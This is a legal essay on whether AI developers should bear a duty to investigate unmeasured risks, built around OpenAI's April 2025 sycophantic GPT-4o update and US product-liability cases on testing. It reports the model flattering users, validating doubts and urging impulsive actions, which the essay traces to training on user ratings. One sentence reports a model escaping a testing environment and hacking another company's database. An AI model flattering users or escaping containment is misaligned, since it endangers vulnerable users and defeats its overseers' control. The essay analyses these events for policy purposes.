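# Should AI developers bear a legal duty to investigate risks they have not yet measured?

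## What would a duty to investigate unmeasured risks mean?

AI developers test their models before releasing them, and they mostly decide for themselves what to test for. A legal duty to investigate would narrow that freedom. Developers would have to search for dangers they have not yet measured, and would face some legal consequence if they did not. Courts and legislatures have long required companies to act on dangers they know about. Whether companies must also search for dangers they do not know about is a harder question, and for AI it is still largely open.

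### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short notice OpenAI published a few days later. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, and concedes that such behavior can raise safety concerns, including for mental health. Staff watched the new version over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

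OpenAI had tested the model on questions in subjects such as math, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. In-house experts had spent time talking to it, which the company calls "vibe checks". In an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. The company's safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users, though they also covered answers to questions about suicide and health.

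None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not yet made that work part of its release process. The experts who tried the model did not flag sycophancy by name, though some worried about its tone and style, and some reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed those impressions against the favorable numbers and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

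OpenAI's early explanation of the cause also suggests why its tests missed the problem. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, a developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of the kind that score well. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. Several changes that had each looked beneficial alone seem to have together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test was poorly suited to catch this because it also measured whether users liked the answers. All of this comes from OpenAI itself, but a company has little reason to falsely admit that it ran no test.

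### Frontier models and evaluations

When GPT-4o came out in May 2024, it was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the function, but the developer of a frontier model starts with a vast array of numbers, called weights, set more or less at random. A learning algorithm feeds in text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with what actually came next, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. After a great many repetitions, the model predicts well, and further training shapes it into an assistant or an agent.

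No one ever writes down how a model will behave with a lonely teenager or a delusional user. The developer has to find out, mainly through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluation might test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, which is a capability, or whether it flatters people, which is a tendency. A model may score very well on capability tests even though nobody has tested its tendencies.

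An unmeasured risk is a possible harm for which the developer has run no test that could show how likely or severe it is. Every developer of a frontier model will have many such risks, and nobody could measure them all, because the list of possible tests for a general-purpose model is endless. A carmaker knows that people will drive its cars, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not foresee how people will use it. OpenAI wrote that a year earlier it had not seen people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice nearly as much, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

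### Four kinds of risk

It helps to sort risks by what the developer knows and what it could have learned.

Some risks are known, meaning the developer already has evidence of them. According to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its biological evaluations put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Other risks are suspected but unmeasured, because someone has raised the possibility but nobody has run a test that could settle it. Some risks have not occurred to anyone at the company, but reasonable testing would have revealed them. Others are undiscoverable at the time, because no test then available would have exposed them.

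Sycophancy in the April 2025 update was suspected but unmeasured. Staff had discussed it, and Ramakrishnan cites outside research by Sharma and colleagues, first posted in 2023, on language models' sycophantic tendencies and users' preference for sycophantic answers. Reasonable testing would probably have measured it. OpenAI was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process within a week of the rollback, which suggests that the obstacle had been low priority more than scientific difficulty. These evaluations measure how often a model flatters, which was easy enough to test for in April 2025, but it was much harder to test how often flattery injures someone, because that depends on who is talking to the model, about what, and for how many weeks.

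A duty to investigate is most clearly useful when a developer already suspects a risk. The developer knows where to look, and a court or regulator can point to the internal discussion or research project and ask why no test followed. The duty adds less when the risk is known, because the developer must by then warn people, fix the problem or hold back the release, though it may still need to learn how large the danger is.

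Risks that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with, because somebody must decide how wide a search was reasonable. Under the legal concept of constructive knowledge, courts treat a company as knowing what reasonable care would have revealed. Otherwise, a company could avoid liability by never looking. A duty to test cannot cover undiscoverable risks, because there is no test for them. But a developer that ran no tests has little basis for saying which of its risks are undiscoverable, and a risk can become discoverable once people start using the model and the developer monitors what happens.

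### How an injured person sues

In the United States, most of the law on such questions is tort law, which lets an injured person claim compensation for a wrong other than a breach of contract. It is mainly state law, made mostly by judges case by case. According to Ramakrishnan, the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers now is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care.

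The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists four things that the plaintiff, the person suing, must ordinarily prove. First, the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty, as a motorist owes pedestrians reasonable care. Second, the defendant breached that duty, perhaps by looking at a phone instead of the road. Third, the plaintiff suffered an injury the law recognizes, such as physical harm or property damage; courts are more reluctant to compensate purely financial loss. Fourth, the breach caused the injury, meaning that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them was direct enough. The requirement of a direct link typically excludes injuries that the defendant could not reasonably have anticipated.

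Suppose a user told the April version he was thinking of stopping his medication, the model praised the idea, and he ended up in hospital. (Several real lawsuits allege that GPT-4o did far worse.) He would argue that OpenAI owed reasonable care to people its product foreseeably put at risk, and that a careful developer would have tested for sycophancy. A California jury would have to decide how "a reasonably careful person would have acted" in OpenAI's situation. He would also have to show that the missing test made a difference. That could be difficult, because OpenAI launched despite the unease of some of its own testers, and its lawyers could argue that it would have launched despite a mediocre test score too.

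Under strict liability, the defendant pays for an injury even if it took all due care. The classic examples are keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas, and courts are slow to add to the list. A duty to investigate would add little to strict liability in its pure form, because the developer pays whether or not it investigated the risk.

In products liability, the law on harm from defective products, a seller's liability only sometimes depends on whether it took care. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars, publishes influential summaries of American law called Restatements. Under its 1965 text, reprinted in CALI's open casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, the seller of an unreasonably dangerous defective product was liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". The 1998 replacement, part of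 the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, divides defects into three categories, each with its own legal standard.

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, even if the maker was careful. Its design is defective when a reasonable alternative could have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Its warnings are defective when reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced those risks and the product is not reasonably safe without them. Whether a defect is in manufacturing or design can decide a case. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), the owner of a Ford pickup said that its rear axle had come apart and caused his crash, while Ford said that the crash had broken the axle. A jury awarded him $215,380, but the Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jurors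 that a manufacturing defect requires a deviation from the maker's specifications.

The manufacturing category fits the April update badly. Ramakrishnan observes that courts generally reserve it for flaws in a particular unit rather than a whole product line, and OpenAI's users were all talking to the same model. A design claim seems to fit better, because OpenAI already had a less sycophantic alternative in the previous version. So does a warning claim, because the company did not announce the update in advance and admits that its release notes said too little about the changes. But design and warning claims both depend on "foreseeable risks", so courts would still have to ask what the developer should have found out, even though people often call this body of law strict. All this assumes that a model counts as a "product", which courts have yet to settle.

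### Three meanings of "legal duty"

People who call for a duty to investigate may have quite different things in mind.

The most modest version of the duty makes investigation one factor in judging whether a developer took reasonable care. A jury weighs the developer's failure to test for the danger along with the other evidence. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine a company that releases a powerful system without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse or adding reasonable safeguards. A bad actor then uses it to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They think it plausible that the company would be liable under existing law. However, this version takes effect only after someone is hurt and sues, so a developer that skips the test pays nothing if no harm follows.

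A stronger version would let a plaintiff sue over the failure to investigate itself, without having to prove that the model's design was defective. The plaintiff would normally still have to show injury and causation. Ramakrishnan raises an intermediate option, in which a legislature would leave the ordinary claim as it is but let a successful plaintiff collect damages beyond compensation from a developer that took no reasonable measures to discover the harmful incident, or that hired no independent experts to look for risks of that kind.

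The third version is ex ante regulation, a legal obligation that an agency can enforce before anyone is hurt. Officials could demand the test, inspect the results and fine a developer that had none. Ramakrishnan ultimately recommends this version, arguing that developers "must be legally required to investigate" and that independent parties should have the power to check that they do it properly. He was warier in 2024, when he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that command-and-control regulation of AI might be premature. A few legislatures have since enacted similar duties for frontier developers.

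The choice makes a large practical difference. Most people who used the April update suffered no harm that a court would compensate, so OpenAI would owe them nothing under either tort version, however poor its testing. A regulator, by contrast, could have acted on the missing evaluation alone. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. A regulatory duty to test would therefore also strengthen the case of anyone who was later injured.

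### Testing before release and monitoring after it

A duty of any of these types could require testing before release, monitoring afterwards, or both. Before release, the developer can still hold the model back without putting the public at risk, but it sees only what its testers think to try. After release, it sees how people actually use the model, but those people bear the risk in the meantime. In April 2025 monitoring worked within a weekend because the flattery was obvious. A few days of monitoring would be much less likely to reveal a slower harm, such as users' growing emotional dependence on a model. OpenAI also says that its A/B tests lacked the signals to show sycophancy in enough detail, and monitoring that relied on the same measurements would have the same gap.

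OpenAI could withdraw the update because the model ran on its own systems. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, so testing before release matters far more for such a model.

It is also not always clear when a "release" happens. The April update changed GPT-4o, an existing model. OpenAI had shipped five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it expected this one to be fairly subtle. A statute that required tests only for new models would not have covered it. A duty that began at release would also come too late to prevent harm during internal use and testing, which start well before the public sees a model. Ramakrishnan reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained testing environment and hacked into another company's online database. Investigation can itself be dangerous, so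 a developer with a duty to investigate would need to do so carefully.

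## Does tort law already require manufacturers to test?

American judges have said for more than a century that manufacturers must test what they sell, but most refuse to let an injured person sue over a missing test alone. They see testing as a means of making a safe product and warning people of its dangers, so they expect the plaintiff to prove that the product or its warnings fell short. A missing test still counts as evidence of carelessness.

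### From a car wheel to asbestos

In the nineteenth century, a person hurt by a badly made product could usually sue only the seller they had dealt with directly. New York's highest court broke with that rule in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), which Open Casebook's *Products Liability* reprints. A wheel on Donald MacPherson's Buick had collapsed and injured him. Buick had bought the wheel from a reputable supplier and argued that it had no duty to inspect it. The court held that a company selling finished cars first had to put the components through "ordinary and simple tests."

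According to the summary at the head of the opinion in Open Casebook, a car is reasonably certain to endanger life if its maker is negligent, and the maker knows that people other than the purchaser will use it "without new tests". The maker therefore has to check the wheel if nobody later will.

*MacPherson* required Buick to do very little searching, because everyone knew that wheels could break and Buick only had to find the defective ones. Asbestos was a harder problem because it injured people even when made exactly as intended, and the injuries took decades to appear.

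*Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), Judge Wisdom's opinion for the federal appeals court that covers Texas, describes how Clarence Borel installed industrial insulation from 1936 until 1969. At the end of a day he blew asbestos dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls". He and his workmates knew the dust was bad for them but believed it dissolved in the lungs. In January 1969 a biopsy showed that he had asbestosis, an irreversible lung disease. A year later surgeons removed his right lung because of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. He died before his lawsuit went to trial, and his widow continued it.

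Borel had sued eleven manufacturers, and six remained when the jury gave its verdict. The manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger until about 1968. But doctors had universally accepted the hazard by the mid-1930s, American reports of asbestosis in insulation workers went back to 1934, and the manufacturers' own expert witness agreed that the disease was common knowledge in the 1930s.

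The manufacturers relied on a 1945 survey of insulation workers in Navy shipyards, which found only three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But 95 percent of the men had been in the trade for less than ten years, and asbestosis usually takes between ten and twenty-five years to show, sometimes longer, so the survey could not have shown how large the risk was. In 1965, a study of 1,522 insulation workers by Selikoff and colleagues found signs of the disease in almost half of them, and in over 90 percent of those with more than forty years' experience.

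None of the six companies had ever tested how its product affected the workers who installed it, or checked whether those workers were breathing more dust than the limit that a body of industrial hygienists had recommended since 1947. Judge Wisdom held that a manufacturer must have the knowledge and skill of an expert in its field. It must keep up with the science and do its own testing, with research "commensurate with the dangers involved", and may not wait for others to discover the dangers. The court upheld the jury's award of $79,436.24, before deductions for earlier settlements.

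Borel's complaint listed the failure to test as one of the manufacturers' negligent acts, but the jury found that Borel had been negligent too, and he recovered damages under strict liability for the sale of a dangerous product without a warning. Strict liability required the manufacturers to warn only of dangers they could reasonably have foreseen. Wisdom used the duty to test to decide what they could have foreseen, an early form of the rule that a seller is treated as knowing what reasonable testing would reveal. His language about research also went further than the facts required, because a manufacturer that had only read the medical journals would have known enough to warn Borel.

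### Why a missing test is not a claim of its own

Esther Kociemba sued the drug company G.D. Searle in 1985, alleging that its Cu-7 intrauterine contraceptive device had made her infertile. The jury cleared Searle of negligence in designing and manufacturing the device, but found that it had negligently failed to warn of the risks and, separately, had negligently failed to test the device. It also found that Searle had made intentional misrepresentations, and awarded $1.75 million in compensation and $7 million in punitive damages. Searle asked Judge Renner to throw out the finding on testing, arguing that Minnesota law recognized no claim for negligent failure to test, and he agreed.

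*Kociemba v. GD Searle & Co* (1989), a decision of the federal district court in Minnesota, is now the most widely cited authority for that position, according to Bexis (2010), a defense lawyer who blogs about drug and device litigation. Renner's argument, which Bexis reproduced in an earlier post, is as follows.

1. Manufacturers test their products to discover defects and dangers.
2. A manufacturer that discovers one should change the design, change the manufacturing process or warn consumers. A test protects users only by leading to one of these changes.
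3. Suppose that the manufacturer has already designed the product safely, made it properly and given adequate warnings. The test would have changed nothing, so its absence cannot have injured anyone.
4. Suppose instead that, for want of a test, the manufacturer sold a product with a bad design, a manufacturing flaw or a poor warning. The injured person can then sue over that defect.

Renner concluded that the duty to test is only a "subpart" of the duties to design, manufacture and warn with care. The jury's finding that Searle had failed to warn Kociemba still stood.

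The rule matters more to plaintiffs whose other claims have failed. In *Branham v. Ford Motor Co.* (2010), the plaintiff could not show that the sleeve on a Ford seatbelt was unreasonably dangerous. The South Carolina Supreme Court also rejected the claim that Ford had failed to test it, because a failure to test could not have caused the injury without a dangerous defect. In *American Tobacco Co. v. Grinnell* (1997), the plaintiffs said the company should have tested its cigarettes to learn what to warn smokers about. The Texas Supreme Court found that claim "inextricably intertwined" with the claim about warnings and did not let it proceed separately.

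Bexis lists more than fifty such decisions, on products from rope slings to breast implants. The list shows how many states follow the rule, but it deliberately leaves out the contrary decisions. In *Hoffman v. Sterling Drug* (1973), a federal appeals court applying Pennsylvania law held that a jury could find that a manufacturer had not adequately tested its drug for harmful side effects. Pennsylvania's courts later said the state had never recognized a separate claim for failure to test, and the court that decided *Hoffman* agreed in 2000, saying it could find no authority for one. Texas law may be less settled than *Grinnell* suggests, because an opinion in litigation over the heartburn drug Zantac cites a decision that found an independent Texas claim for negligent failure to test.

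Even courts that follow the majority rule let juries hear evidence of inadequate testing. In *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare* (1998), another breast implant case, the highest court of Massachusetts held that inadequate testing is relevant to whether a product's design, manufacture or warnings were defective, but is not a separate ground for liability. The hypothetical ChatGPT user who stopped his medication could use the lack of a sycophancy test to support a claim that the model's design or warnings were defective, but he could not sue OpenAI for that lack alone.

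If a court decided that a model was not a "product", the plaintiff could plead ordinary negligence, which in most settings does not require a defect. Renner's reasoning would still be an obstacle, because it is mainly about causation, which he would have to prove in a negligence claim too.

Renner's argument is sound as far as it goes, but much depends on what "adequate" means in the third step. Suppose that nobody in the field knows about a danger and that only a long study would reveal it. A label that omits the danger is adequate when measured against what scientists know, so the manufacturer has no defect to answer for, even though a test might have prevented the injury. To close this gap, a court would have to judge the warning by what the study would have found.

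In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (Reardon, 1999), a California appeals court saw no basis for extending a manufacturer's duty beyond its continuing duty to warn of known or knowable side effects. The case concerned silicone breast implants and had already gone to trial twice. The plaintiff argued that proper long-term tests would have revealed information that scientists at the time neither knew nor could have known. In the passage that Bexis quotes, the court refused to impose liability where the link to the injury was "the unknown outcome of testing that was not done".

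Bexis approves, arguing that a plaintiff could otherwise always claim that one more test would have found the danger in time. That worry about hindsight is fair, but the result is that a manufacturer has the least to fear where nobody has done the research. The asbestos companies lost because outside doctors had been publishing about the danger for decades. A frontier developer may be the only party with the user records and model access that a comparable study would need, so if it does not investigate, a plaintiff may have no outside literature to cite.

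### A drug too dangerous for anyone

*Lance v. Wyeth* shows how a plaintiff can avoid the rule in an extreme kind of case. In a suit over the diet drug Redux, the plaintiff accused Wyeth of "unreasonable marketing" and "negligent failure to withdraw", among other things. She told the Pennsylvania Superior Court that these claims were valid because they resembled a claim for failure to test. Bexis reports that the court answered in 2010 that Pennsylvania had no independent claim for failure to test, and that any duty to test would be part of her design and warning claims.

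Before the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, she no longer pressed testing as a separate claim and conceded that it was "part and parcel" of her claim about marketing. In 2014 the court let the marketing claim proceed. Under the court's reasoning, a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too dangerous for anyone to take. The plaintiff does not have to propose a better design or label, because the careful course was not to sell the drug.

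The words "should know" make the decision relevant to a duty to investigate, because reasonable care can include testing. But few products are too dangerous for anyone to use. Someone injured by a general-purpose AI model that helps most of its users could hardly meet that standard, though the claim might suit a model that could do catastrophic damage in anyone's hands.

### The Gilead decision

California's Supreme Court considered a bolder claim in the *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* in 2026. The plaintiffs conceded that the drug they had taken was not defective, but sued its manufacturer for being slow to develop a better one.

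Gilead Sciences began selling TDF, an HIV treatment, in 2001. According to Justice Groban's (2026) majority opinion in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, Gilead was by then investigating a related compound, TAF, as a possible backup. It ran a fourteen-day trial in which twenty people took TAF and ten took TDF. The plaintiffs say the trial confirmed earlier laboratory findings suggesting that TAF worked as well as TDF at a much lower dose, with less danger to kidneys, bones and teeth. In 2004 Gilead announced that it had stopped developing TAF because the compound did not look different enough from TDF. It resumed development in 2010 and won approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in November 2015, two years before its patent on TDF expired.

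The plaintiffs alleged that Gilead had shelved TAF to protect sales of TDF, and could have had the safer drug on the market by 2006. Gilead denied knowing that TAF was safer. It said it would have gone "all-in" if the trial had shown that TAF was clearly better, because such a drug would have earned it an extra $1 billion. A lower appeals court allowed the negligence claim to go ahead in 2024, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision six to one on August 3, 2026.

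Groban expressed "substantial doubt" that a manufacturer could ever be negligent toward users of a product without a defect, but did not decide the point. He assumed that such a duty might exist and asked whether there were good enough reasons to exempt decisions about developing an alternative drug. California courts answer that kind of question using factors from a 1968 case, *Rowland v. Christian*, including how foreseeable the harm was, how closely it was connected to the defendant's conduct, and what burdens a duty would create.

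Groban held that a company that stops developing a drug after a two-week trial cannot foresee that the delay will hurt anyone. A manufacturer cannot reliably know that a new drug is safer than an old one until it has finished large, late-stage trials, because small early trials can miss side effects that are rare or slow to appear. The FDA estimates that only about a third of drugs in mid-stage trials move on to the large ones, and that 25 to 30 percent of those go further. The connection to the plaintiffs' injuries was also remote, because TAF might have failed its later trials, the FDA might have refused it, or a patient's doctor might have preferred TDF, as some still do.

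The burden was heavy because the duty would in effect have forced Gilead to run those later trials. Gilead had estimated that further trials and approval would cost around $100 million, and when it resumed work, it needed another five years. Groban wrote that such a rule would require companies to spend years and large sums on drugs that "may ultimately yield no benefit to anyone".

He also feared that the duty would distort research. Companies might fund small improvements to existing drugs and neglect diseases that have no treatment, since only the failure to improve an existing drug could get them sued. They might avoid early studies of backup drugs, because a promising result could later become evidence against them. They might also hold back a good drug until they had tested every alternative. Most of these arguments came from Gilead and outside groups that filed briefs. They are plausible,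 but the court had little evidence of how companies respond to such liability.

Chief Justice Guerrero agreed with the result but not the reasoning. In her view, a century of decisions going back to *MacPherson* had already settled that a plaintiff must prove a defect, and assuming otherwise, even for argument's sake, would create needless doubt in other industries. Justice Kruger joined the majority but wrote separately, with two colleagues, to stress that the court had made the assumption only for argument's sake and that existing precedent ruled out the plaintiffs' theory. Four of the seven justices thus wrote or joined opinions saying that precedent was already against the plaintiffs, so the present court is unlikely to recognize the broader duty it declined to rule out.

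Justice Evans, the lone dissenter, started from the California statute that makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. She would have let a jury decide what Gilead knew. She pointed out that juries already weigh difficult scientific evidence in asbestos and malpractice cases, and that Gilead could still have paused TAF for a good reason under a duty to act reasonably. She doubted that a company learns much about its own drug from FDA approval, since the company supplies the data. She also cited an $82 million estimate for the remaining work, taken from internal documents, at a time when Gilead held over $700 million in cash and securities. Patients could not get these drugs from another company because Gilead had exclusive rights to the whole family.

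Evans also objected that the exemption seemed to cover a company that had completed its late-stage trials and knew that its new drug was safer. This is her best point, because Groban argued mainly that a company can know this only after those trials, yet he did not limit the holding to companies that had not run them.

### What Gilead implies for a product already on sale

*Gilead* concerned an unreleased alternative to a drug that the plaintiffs accepted was not defective. Groban left unchanged the ordinary claims over products on the market, including claims for negligent design and for failure to warn of known or reasonably knowable risks. He also said that keeping an existing drug's warnings accurate is a much lighter burden than developing a new drug. A California court can therefore still ask what a manufacturer should have found out about the product it was selling.

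Some of the reasoning does not carry over to such a product. No regulator or doctor stood between OpenAI and its users in April 2025, and the company could withdraw the sycophantic update on its own authority. The burden could also be far smaller, since adding sycophancy tests to a release process is hardly comparable to running a $100 million program of trials. But a study of whether months of conversation make people emotionally dependent on a model would be more like a late-stage drug trial, and a court that took Groban's view of burdens might well hesitate to require it.

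Groban reasoned that Gilead could not foresee harm from the delay because it had not yet done the research that would show which drug was safer. Extending this argument about foreseeability to products on the market would be dangerous, because a company could excuse itself from any test by pointing out that it did not yet know the result. That would contradict *Borel*, which required asbestos companies to investigate because they were exposing workers to their product. The plaintiffs in *Gilead* were exposed to TDF, but they did not claim that Gilead had studied TDF too little.

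*Gilead* would apply almost directly to a developer that had a safer model in its laboratory and was slow to release it. Users who conceded that the current model was not defective would probably lose in California. They would do better to argue that its design was defective because a safer one was available, an argument Groban expressly left open. Users of the April 2025 update could cite the version it replaced as the safer design.

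Developers will probably rely most on Groban's point about hindsight. He accepted that juries could judge products on the market because the scientific evidence about them is "relatively complete" by the time of sale. That is rarely true of a frontier model. Its developer can run only some of the possible tests and must choose among them with little evidence, much as Gilead chose among drug candidates. A developer could argue that a jury should not second-guess that choice years later. The plaintiff would cite *Borel*, which required research in proportion to the danger. But neither *MacPherson* nor *Borel* held a manufacturer liable for missing a kind of danger that nobody had yet described. Buick knew that wheels could break, and doctors had been describing asbestosis since the 1920s.

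## Is a developer excused if the risk was not known at release?

A developer sued over a danger that nobody had described will argue that it could not have known about it. Lawyers call this the state-of-the-art defense, and most American courts accept it in some form. For a duty to investigate, much depends on how courts interpret "could not have known." A danger may be unknown because no test could have revealed it, or because nobody ran a test that would have.

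Lawyers use the same name for two different arguments. The first is that nobody could have discovered the danger when the product went on sale. The second is that the manufacturer knew of the danger, but nobody yet knew how to make the product safer and keep it useful. A developer that had no means of learning that its model encouraged delusions would make the first argument. A developer that knows users can prompt its model to break its safety rules, but has found no complete fix, would make the second. The second argument is the weaker excuse, because a company that knows of a danger can still warn people or hold the product back.

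Both arguments require more than showing that the rest of the industry did no better. New Jersey's highest court has explained that the state of the art includes both common practice and safer designs that were practical at the time. If no AI company was testing for sycophancy in April 2025, that would show what common practice was, but a test was still feasible, since OpenAI began adding one soon afterwards.

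### New Jersey rejects the defense, then restores it

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court considered six suits by asbestos workers and their families. The manufacturers said that until the 1960s American doctors had thought only workers in asbestos textile mills, who breathed far more dust, were in danger. That account fits badly with the evidence in *Borel*, but the court assumed it was true. Justice Pashman, writing for a unanimous court, held that it still would not excuse the manufacturers.

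The workers had sued in strict liability, which Pashman took to concern the product and not the manufacturer's conduct. On that view, asbestos without a warning was unsafe even if nobody knew of the danger. The manufacturers objected that nobody can warn of an unknowable risk. Pashman replied that the court was deciding who should pay, not what the manufacturers should have done. He thought the companies and their customers should bear the cost rather than the sick workers.

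The manufacturers had treated the limits of scientific knowledge as outside their control, but Pashman observed that those limits are "partly determined by how much industry invests in safety research." If manufacturers had to pay for hazards they failed to discover, they would have a reason to invest more. He also doubted that a trial could establish what had been discoverable. Experts in the history of science would have to speculate about what scientists could have learned in a given year and, if the industry had spent too little on research, work out what it would have learned by spending enough.

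The court retreated two years later in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman's father, a doctor, gave her the antibiotic Declomycin several times between 1960 and 1963, when she was a small child, and her teeth grew in gray. Its manufacturer, Lederle, said the side effect was unknown at the time.

Declomycin was one of a family of antibiotics called tetracyclines. A 1956 article reported that tetracycline built up in the bones and teeth of mice, and a 1959 article described dark staining in 40 of 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had taken massive doses. Feldman's expert thought that Lederle should have started investigating the whole family in 1956. Lederle's expert answered that only controlled studies could show whether Declomycin itself stained permanent teeth. Declomycin went on sale in 1959, and permanent teeth developing that year would take two and a half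 years to come through.

Justice Schreiber held that a manufacturer must warn of dangers that it knew about or should have known about from information "reasonably available or obtainable". He rejected liability for unknowable dangers, remarking that a warning of such a danger "warns one of nothing". He confined *Beshada* to its circumstances but did not overrule it, and the New Jersey courts were still reciting its rule in 2020.

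The defense that Schreiber restored was demanding. As in *Borel*, a manufacturer must know what an expert would know, and at least where public health is at stake, a court may expect it to seek information about how people use its product. Complaints from a substantial number of doctors or consumers can oblige it to warn. Schreiber also made the manufacturer prove that the information was unavailable, because it is the expert, often does its own testing and profits from the sale. He ordered a new trial because Lederle's letters showed that it knew of the staining by the end of 1962, and it had sold Declomycin without a warning for most of another year.

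Lederle's second argument, about design, was that all prescription drugs are "unavoidably unsafe" and therefore protected from strict liability by a special rule, comment k to the 1965 Restatement. The standard example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which could do serious damage but prevented a dreadful death. Schreiber refused to exempt every drug, and added that even a drug nobody can make safer needs a proper warning.

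*Feldman* suggests that evidence about one product can put a company on notice about a similar one. In 1963 the FDA told Lederle that there was practically no clinical evidence against Declomycin specifically, but the court thought Lederle knew enough to warn. Likewise, given the earlier research on sycophancy in other language models, a developer could hardly claim it had no reason to suspect the problem before anyone had studied its latest model.

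### California and Massachusetts

California's Supreme Court accepted the defense for claims about warnings in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991). Carl Anderson, an electrician at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard from 1941 to 1976, said he had developed asbestosis from working near people who installed and removed insulation. Justice Panelli ruled that the manufacturers could present evidence that the risk was neither known nor knowable when they sold their products. Otherwise, he wrote, a manufacturer would become the "virtual insurer" of its product's safe use. He also drew on an earlier California drug case, in which the court worried that companies would develop fewer new products if later scientific advances could make them liable.

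Panelli insisted that strict liability for a missing warning still differed from negligence. A manufacturer whose own tests contradict the findings of outside scientists might reasonably decide not to warn, which could be a defense to a negligence claim. It would not be a defense in strict liability, because the manufacturer must warn of dangers that the scientific community knew about. If California courts treat AI models as products, a developer could not rely on its own reassuring evaluation once outside researchers had established the danger. Justice Mosk, who dissented in part, thought the two kinds of claim were often hard to tell apart in practice, since both depend on what the manufacturer knew or should have known.

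Justice Broussard agreed with the result but stressed that the ruling covered only warnings. Californians can also prove that a product's design is defective by showing that it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Broussard thought that evidence about the limits of science might be irrelevant to such a claim, and cited a toxic shock syndrome case in which the plaintiff had used a tampon in the ordinary way. The hypothetical ChatGPT user who stopped his medication could try bringing the same kind of claim. Most people would not expect a chatbot to praise that decision, regardless of what OpenAI could have discovered beforehand. The majority in *Anderson* did not decide the point.

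Massachusetts followed *Beshada* from 1984 until 1998, when its highest court abandoned that rule in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp*, a case about silicone breast implants. Heyer-Schulte had made the implants in 1976 and received 129 complaints of ruptures that year. It had also partly funded an animal study that found gel moving from ruptured implants into the surrounding tissue. Yet it carried out few animal studies and no clinical ones. The gel passed toxicity tests at seven and thirty days but failed at ninety, when it caused markedly more inflammation and fibrous tissue than the control material. Heyer-Schulte kept using the gel, and there was no evidence in the trial record that it ever repeated the ninety-day test.

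The court upheld the jury's finding of negligence. Justice Greaney then abandoned the hindsight rule for warnings, reasoning that the law should encourage "conduct that is capable of being performed." From then on, manufacturers in Massachusetts would not be liable for failing to warn of risks that were unforeseeable at the time of sale or that reasonable testing could not have discovered.

*Vassallo* also shows how hard it can be to know what a test would have found if it was never run. Longer studies would very probably have revealed more about scarring and inflammation, because the ninety-day test had already pointed to both. Florence Vassallo's experts also blamed the implants for an unusual autoimmune disease. Greaney noted that no study of disease patterns in the population had definitively established that link, more than twenty years after the implants were made. Nobody can say with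 confidence that testing in 1976 would have found it.

### Comment m and the missing test

Greaney based the new rule on comment m, an explanatory note to section 2 of the 1998 Restatement. Under the passages he quoted, manufacturers have a duty to perform reasonable testing before marketing a product, and to discover the risks, and the ways of avoiding them, that such testing would reveal. Under the next sentence, a seller is therefore "charged with knowledge of what reasonable testing would reveal."

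Suppose the ChatGPT user sues because OpenAI never warned him that the April 2025 update flattered people, and OpenAI replies that it had not measured sycophancy. A court applying comment m would decide what reasonable testing would have shown and treat OpenAI as though it had seen the result. It would then decide whether a company that knew the result should have warned its users.

Comment m therefore creates a duty to investigate. The duty is indirect because a developer that skipped a test is not liable if the test would have found nothing. Comment m still closes much of the gap in Judge Renner's argument in *Kociemba*, since a warning can be inadequate even if no scientist had yet studied the risk.

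Courts would still have to decide how specific the discoverable danger must be. A short test of the April update would have revealed the flattery, but probably not that it would lead anyone to stop taking medication. OpenAI should have known of the danger if knowledge of the general tendency is enough, but it has a much better defense if the test had to reveal the particular injury.

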